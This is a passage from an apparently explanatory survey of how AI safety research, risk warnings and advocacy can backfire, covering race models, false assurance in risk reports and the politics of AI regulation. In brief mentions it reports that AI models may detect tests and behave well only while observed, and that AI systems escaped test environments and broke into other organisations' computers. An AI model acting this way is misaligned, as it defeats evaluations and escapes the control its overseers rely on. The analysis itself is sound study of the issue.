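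For companies, Modeling Cooperation considers a net rise in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Risk rises overall in the tradeoff model only if the advance improves safety at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins. In the worked example, boldness became attractive because the technique met the first condition, halving the bold system's failure rate too. If it had worked only on the cautious system, caution would have been worth 38 and boldness would have stayed at 20. A technique that makes modest systems safer but not the most powerful ones gives developers a reason to keep building modest systems.

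The model also leaves out the possibility that safety advances encourage researchers to develop technologies that raise the maximum achievable performance. This could shrink the benefit by giving even reckless companies some room to respond by taking more risk, though probably less room than careful companies have.

These results are theoretical, and nobody knows how strongly real AI companies would respond. Modeling Cooperation lists a lack of regulation among the conditions that worsen risk compensation, and concludes that technical research may not be enough without attention to governance. In the worked example, a legal limit of 2% on the chance of disaster would have forced the developer to stay cautious after the failure rates halved, and the risk would have fallen to 1%. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would have to measure that chance, which nobody can yet do for an AI catastrophe.

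### Helping the more careful developer

If careful developers are the ones most likely to respond badly to a small safety advance, helping them win might seem better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this idea with a model in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. In the basic version, each developer also has its own chance of causing a disaster that would hurt them all. The researchers numerically computed the spending plans at which no developer would gain by changing its own plan alone.

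A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of disaster as low as one likes, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can win while still being safe. With more ordinary subsidies, helping a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors is usually better for safety than helping the competitors, but helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes a disaster more likely.

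This is awkward for anyone who joins or funds an AI company because it seems a bit more responsible than the others. In the model, however, a safety-conscious developer is one that believes safety is expensive and that it therefore has to spend more on it. A company that simply cares more about catastrophe may not fit this definition, and under other definitions the case for subsidising the safety-conscious developer becomes unreliable. The result is therefore a reason to doubt such support more than a prediction that it will do harm.

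The developers may instead differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into performance. If more powerful systems are much harder to make safe, helping the more efficient developer is better, because helping the other one closes the gap and encourages both to cut corners on safety. Cheaper computing power for everyone can also do harm. Suppose the developers are identical and both safety and performance grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. Lower prices then make a disaster more likely whenever doubling a system's performance more than halves its odds of staying safe with safety spending unchanged.

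### The "climb to Armageddon"

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could be dangerous even if no developer deliberately takes more risk. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong because she would still fall, but from higher up, and might die instead of breaking a few bones.

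Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. AI will eventually suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

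The argument's conclusion is that we should not provide safety measures. This doesn't apply to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't allow the instruments to become more dangerous. The philosophers present the conclusion as a puzzle rather than as obviously right. Anyone who finds it absurd has to decide which premise to reject.

Cappelen and colleagues call the first of three possible replies "optimism". It rejects the premise that failure is certain. They answer that making accidents rarer is not enough, because the longer the first accident is delayed, the more damage it does. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices ("bottlenecking"), and because near-perfect safety requires fine control while almost any careless use of great power does damage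 (the "perfection barrier"). AI might help with safety as it grows more powerful, but even if its power to protect kept pace with its power to harm on average, harm would sometimes get ahead by chance ("equilibrium fluctuation"). The later this happened, the more damage it would do.

The premise still has to be very nearly true for the argument to work. Suppose that without safety measures a failure is certain and would do one unit of damage, while a failure with them would come later and do ten. Safety measures then reduce the expected damage only if they lower the chance of ever failing to below 10%. If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the late one all eight billion, the chance of the late failure would have to be below one in 800,000. Few people would claim that any safety programme could achieve this, so Optimism is a weak reply if an early failure would remove the later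 danger.

Mitigation means limiting the damage when AI fails, rather than preventing the failure, as a safety net would for the climber. This challenges the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation meets the same obstacles as prevention, and that undoing harm is often harder than avoiding it. Mitigation can also change when failures happen. If some failures come earlier and others later, with the average time unchanged, the extra damage from the later ones may outweigh the damage avoided by having the others earlier. But they concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock help the climber get higher and also give her something to grab as she falls, so they could be a good idea even though she would fall from a greater height.

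Holism is an objection based on effects beyond the first failure. One version is that people will learn from a serious accident, and another is that AI's benefits will outweigh even a catastrophe. A third uses the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues list Holism as a challenge to the third premise, but this example fits the second premise better, because the first disaster is larger and yet the world is no worse for it. They reply that AI doom isn't certain, unlike the attacks on the town and city, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one.

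The weakest part of the argument is its focus on a single climb. They reply that if the argument holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas an AI company whose system fails still has its chips, code and expertise, and so do its competitors. Refusing to provide safety measures would keep each new failure small only if every attempt started from a low level of power, or if early failures made people stop.

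Recent events give some support to that last point. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. It took nothing close to 10,000 deaths to prompt this response. But the companies responded to these small failures with more safety work, which developers should not do if the argument is right.

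### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, describes how safety research can do harm by solving the wrong problems. Company leaders and policymakers understand legible problems and are unlikely to allow deployment until these appear solved. But leaders may allow deployment while illegible problems, which are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, remain unsolved. Dai's examples in a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, include the philosophical competence that AI would need to help with safety research, and the risk that AI systems' ability to coordinate will concentrate resources and power.

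Solving a legible problem removes a reason for leaders to delay deploying a powerful AI. Suppose they will deploy it once researchers have solved the legible problems, which will take ten years, and that the illegible problems will take eight, so both are solved before deployment. If extra effort solves the legible problems in five years, leaders would deploy the AI three years before the illegible ones are solved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. Making an illegible problem legible gives leaders a new reason to wait, and Dai considers this almost as good as solving it.

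Several commenters on the post doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will deploy a system despite obvious problems, solving those problems makes the system safer without causing it to be deployed sooner. Dai's argument, like the tradeoff model's warning about small advances, therefore applies best to careful developers.

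Another objection is that researchers may have to solve the legible problems first. Dai attributes a version of this objection to Christiano, who saw RLHF as a first step. Dai responds by asking whether there are less legible problems that would still be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter thought the greater danger was that solutions to legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

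Some readers distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. The simple answer is that "good things are good". But people who advance AI capabilities can give the same answer, since almost everyone wants AI that is both capable and safe. Like safety work, capabilities work does harm only if somebody responds badly to it, in this case by deploying the more capable system too soon or failing to secure it.

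Dai does not estimate how much time would be lost by solving a legible problem or how much risk would be removed, though both matter. One reader said they cared slightly less about protecting people from AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats after reading the post. Those threats are legible, but they could kill many people, and neglecting them would be a serious mistake if the delay Dai hopes for never came.

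### False assurance

False assurance, unlike risk compensation, requires someone to be wrong about how safe a system is. Suppose a new test convinces the developer in the worked example that both failure rates have halved, when neither has changed. The developer switches to the bold system expecting a 10% chance of disaster but faces a 20% chance, ten times the risk it started with. Karnofsky adds in *Quotes* that false assurance may lead people to move on to other work.

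AI companies now publish long assessments of whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

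In October, METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

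The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not independently check the evidence in it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access to private data for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will automate research and development. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

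*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with almost the same name as the company's own document, describes a clearer case of false assurance. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. It then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Until Anthropic noticed the gap, anyone who relied on the original rating was trusting a partly missing safeguard.

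Better tests would help, but Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. It is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has just taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. Safetywashing makes benchmark scores even harder to interpret.

Publishing a flawed assessment can still be better than publishing none, because developers would probably release models anyway and outsiders can criticise an argument only if they can read it. These assessments also don't always reassure readers. Anthropic's August report, for example, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The larger danger is that people will remember that METR agreed but forget that it did so because the model's abilities were limited. Limited abilities are a good reason to think that a particular model is safe,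 but not that a more capable successor will be.

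## Public alarm, new laboratories and political opposition

While a false assurance makes people trust AI too much, a warning that AI might end human control of the world can backfire because it also implies that AI will be immensely powerful. Some people will conclude that they should build it first, or at least keep someone worse from doing so, and the number of competitors will grow. Others would lose money or influence if governments acted on the warning, and they will organise against it.

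### Founders who feared AI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg said on the forum LessWrong that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. He and Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference whose organisers also ran an institute devoted to making superhuman AI safe. Other investors included Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and had begun to fund AI safety work, and Elon Musk, who later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money. These contacts mattered a good deal because few other investors in 2010 would consider a company that aimed to build general intelligence.

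Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which worried people who did not want Google to control advanced AI. One of them was Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In May he emailed Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The exchange is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of court exhibits. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up-like pay if it worked. Musk replied the same evening that the idea was probably worth a conversation. That summer Altman proposed a small elite team under five leaders, including Musk and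 himself. Musk agreed to the whole plan, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI opened in December.

Altman made this proposal because he was alarmed about AI, believed that nobody could stop it, and thought Google was the wrong company to lead. Someone who shared his fear but thought a ban was feasible would have had no reason to start a laboratory.

Donors who worried about AI risk helped OpenAI grow. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky co-founded, gave it $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, hoping to influence its approach to safety. OpenAI later said its non-profit had raised roughly $135 million in donations, so this grant made up more than a fifth of the total.

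By September 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to fear one another. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that the company structure they were negotiating gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which all of them feared Hassabis could create. In the same letter, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, and he left the board a few months later.

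Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted a company whose leaders would take safety seriously as models grew. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to AI safety who was later convicted of fraud, led the next, which raised $580 million. Google and Amazon later invested far more.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause giant AI experiments. The letter brought no pause but prompted discussion of regulation and auditing standards, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence.

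Most of these founders feared AI in the hands of a particular rival, usually a laboratory whose own founders had talked about safety. The emails are good evidence of this because they were written before anyone knew who would succeed. But they are public only because Musk sued. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he is seeking more than $130 billion from Altman in a case that went to trial in April 2026. He alleges that Altman and Brockman betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. Both sides chose exhibits that suited their account of why OpenAI existed. Founders also had reason to talk about safety when recruiting idealistic researchers and asking philanthropists for money.

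### Whether similar laboratories would have appeared anyway

It is much harder to show that the field would have fewer competitors today if nobody had raised the alarm. Google started its Brain research team in 2011 and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, neither out of fear. A neural network's victory in a 2012 image recognition contest convinced large companies that the technology would be profitable. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have since built strong models for commercial and scientific reasons.

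However, most of those developers entered the race for large language models only after OpenAI had shown what such models could do. OpenAI's founders therefore probably changed when the race began, even if it would have happened without them. Altman's argument also implies this, since a new laboratory can only hasten or redirect a technology that nobody can stop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 70% chance that an equivalent to OpenAI would have appeared two years later without any safety motive, and a 30% chance that it would have taken six years. The founders would then have brought such a laboratory forward by an average of 3.2 years (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6). As with GPT-3, dangerous AI would have come forward by much less. If it came forward by a tenth as much, it would arrive nearly four months sooner. If a year of preparation reduces risk by one or five percentage points,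 the two values used in the section on safety research, losing those months would add 0.3 or 1.6 points.

The founders have to argue that their laboratories removed more risk than that, because they were more careful than whoever would have taken their place. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI and Anthropic paid for a large share of the early research on aligning language models, and a company that cared only about profit might have paid for less. But a careful laboratory that competes hard also puts pressure on everyone else, an effect that formal models of races try to capture. Nobody has estimated both effects for any of these companies, and the founding documents cannot settle the matter because they record only what people intended.

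### Governments that answer a warning by building

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop such a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, then approved large sums after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had its own staff, budget and military purpose, and could continue without the German threat.

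American policy on AI in 2025 looked much like this, although officials were mostly reacting to a rival's progress and the promise of economic growth. They wanted to go faster in spite of the safety warnings, not because of them. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The administration published a plan for winning the race in July, and in November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for science, whose urgency he compared to that of the Manhattan Project.

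Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of existential risk to speed up military use of AI while lowering the safety standard it must meet. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, and thought that society, not engineers, should decide what risk was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West show that no such threshold exists for AI. Their claim that this talk has driven military use is less convincing, because a company can want military contracts for the money, and many people who warn of extinction oppose military AI.

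Some governments responded to the alarm with safeguards or talks. In 2023 Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park and set up a state institute to test AI models. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. That September, California enacted a law on the safety of the most advanced models.

In autumn 2026 the US government promoted AI while also taking steps to address its risks. On September 29 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration announced an accord with the industry the same day, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.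 Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, as quoted by ABC News (2026). At its first meeting, however, the force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. It also assigned an official to set up an incident-reporting system, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

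The government may have responded differently in the two cases because officials saw different kinds of evidence. DeepSeek's model showed that a rival was catching up, and officials responded by trying to speed up. In the months before October 2026, AI systems had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, and even an administration that disliked regulation began asking about control. If the kind of evidence explains the difference, a warning that emphasises how powerful AI will be is more likely to backfire than one that shows developers losing control of it. However, two cases from one government are weak evidence, and the later one has so far led to a report and a new office but no restrictions.

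### The fight over state laws

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first major test of whether safety advocates could get a law against catastrophic AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, also by Wiener.

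Opponents next tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge such laws in court. The order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states, from California to South Dakota, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

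Investors also prepared to spend on elections through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

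SB 1047 probably provoked some of this opposition, as the order of events suggests, but AI companies would have organised sooner or later. The cryptocurrency industry had already shown in 2024 that a super PAC could frighten Congress, and AI companies disliked many other state laws, including ones on deepfakes and discrimination. Their campaign against state laws had little success in Congress, and it drew a response from Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Public First received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Anthropic, which grew out of alarm about AI, was thus paying to spread that alarm, which made it an easy target for critics like Sacks.

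### The November 2026 midterms

The industry's money seemed to be working for a while, though most of the candidates Leading the Future had backed were heavy favourites. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 had won their primaries and one had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the crypto super PACs padded their records by giving modest sums to candidates who were always going to win.

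*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by November, groups that wanted stricter control of AI had overtaken the industry's side in spending, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff objected. The table gives the results that analysts cite most often.

| Contest | Who spent what | Result |
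|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary in New York's 12th District | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| Senate election in South Carolina | PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for the Republican, Darline Graham | Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" |
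| Eleven races in which two groups critical of AI attacked a candidate | Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, about $5 million by mid-October | All eleven candidates lost |

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that the industry's groups had failed while the safety groups "won big". He expected Congress to pass a strong law on advanced AI within months, because members would be less afraid of the industry's money.

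The results show that the industry could not protect itself from regulation by spending money. They are much weaker evidence on whether warnings won votes. Democrats swept the country, and most Republicans lost regardless of which side of the AI fight had backed them. Leading the Future entered only one competitive general election, in South Carolina, so its record in such elections rests on a single race. Eleven out of eleven candidates lost, but if each already had a 90% chance of losing in such a year, that would happen almost a third of the time even if the races were independent, and more often in practice because a national swing moves every race together. Public First also spent nearly twice as much as its opponents on Bores and lost.

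Analysts also disagree about how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. These views are compatible, because someone who would have voted for a Democrat anyway can still tell a pollster that AI was a major factor. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, but people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without thinking about catastrophe.

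Even the turn against the industry may have had little to do with campaigners. Hashim and Irwin attribute it mainly to incidents in which AI systems went rogue, which would have frightened people whether or not anyone had predicted them. Earlier warnings may have helped the public and politicians make sense of those incidents, but nobody has measured this.

Safety advocates had long feared that campaigning would turn AI into a party issue, so that one party would block whatever the other proposed. So far the backlash has crossed party lines. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes left-wing and right-wing populists allying against the industry, and Leading the Future itself gave $200,000 to support a sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. But there are signs of change. Tomorrow Together used AI to attack Republicans in close races, and Hashim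 and Irwin expect the industry's donors to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a cause that cost them seats, the victories of 2026 could make later laws harder to pass or keep.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* discusses that editorial and similar criticism in the press.

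Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have that effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One experiment included British as well as American participants. Some people read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

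The extinction headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the one hint that the headlines distracted from those harms. That result was borderline after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

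This is good evidence that people can worry about both. It doesn't show whether extinction warnings crowd out other subjects in newspapers or legislatures, where space and time are limited. The experiments also didn't test how people respond to hearing such warnings for years.

Extinction warnings may not move the public much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they had a practical interest in which messages work, but no obvious reason to prefer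 this result.

A year later, people seemed more willing to listen if the message began with more immediate concerns. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women registered their reactions with a dial. The most effective story began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally to future catastrophes. It worked with both sexes and both ideologies, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Focus groups are small, and a favourable reaction does not show that someone would change their vote.

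These results and the founding of OpenAI suggest that the audience for a warning matters as much as its wording. A warning that doesn't persuade most voters can still convince a few people who have the money and skill to start a laboratory that they should do so. Researchers have tested extinction warnings on thousands of ordinary citizens, but not on founders, investors or generals, whose reactions could do the most damage.

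### Radical activists and moderate ones

Activists who block roads or threaten people might discredit everyone who shares their cause, but they might also make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one group of animal rights or climate activists, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. In the animal rights version, the radical group blocked traffic, poured blood over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

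Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but slightly raised support for the moderate group, by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. Radical aims made little difference. Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour this result, because reading about two groups in quick succession invites comparison. In everyday life, people may hear about a violent protest and months later vaguely associate it with the whole movement.

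Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose, but there were also some signs of polarisation. The survey had no control group, so other news that week may have contributed to these changes. In experiments that Anthropocene Magazine (2025) reported, people turned against disruptive climate activists without turning against action on climate change.

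AI activists have much less public recognition than climate activists, and Social Change Lab suspects that the benefit to moderates depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Telling them apart was a problem in April 2026, when a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old with attempted murder and arson. He had been active on the online forum of Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, but the group said he had never been a member. Reporters also revisited earlier direct action by Stop AI, a separate group with a similar name. Both groups condemned the attack, according to Fortune (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures nevertheless accused AI's critics of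 inspiring political violence.

Condemning the attack was right, and probably also wise. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI, where one attack has had far less time to shape opinion than decades of climate protest. Even if the attack harmed the wider cause, seven months later voters still elected a Congress much more inclined to regulate AI.

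## Pauses, limits and one-sided restraint in a race

Many people who warn about AI want developers to pause or slow down. A developer that does so alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. A pause that binds everyone avoids that problem, but its value still depends on what happens to chips and safety research during the pause. There has never been a long pause to study, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models.

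### Why teams in a race cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

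Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so

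s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with μ, because a small cut in safety is less likely to change the winner when teams differ widely in skill.

In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. The table applies the model's formulas to a race with μ = 2.

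| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, teams may be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own.

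The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption in a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a state that gives up a tenth of full safety in an otherwise even race raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

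When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the first effect is larger unless small leads are very decisive. In their main illustration, public information is safer than private information until the decisiveness parameter m reaches about 6. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that states are safer still if they don't know even their own capability, but real developers always know something about theirs.

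They illustrate the model with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of a missile force it did not have, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. The launch of Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and a close race followed. These cases show how the two effects might work, but they don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to fit it. A false estimate also contributed as much to the missile race as secrecy did.

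For AI, the disagreement is about how much a small lead matters. Telling rivals how close they are is dangerous if being a few weeks ahead lets a developer automate its research and extend its lead, but openness is more likely to make the race less intense if customers can easily switch to a better model later.

### An experiment on racing

Real people may not calculate as the players in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race each other. The main analysis included 338 people. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices also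 raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60%. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers had planned both tests, and neither result was what they expected.

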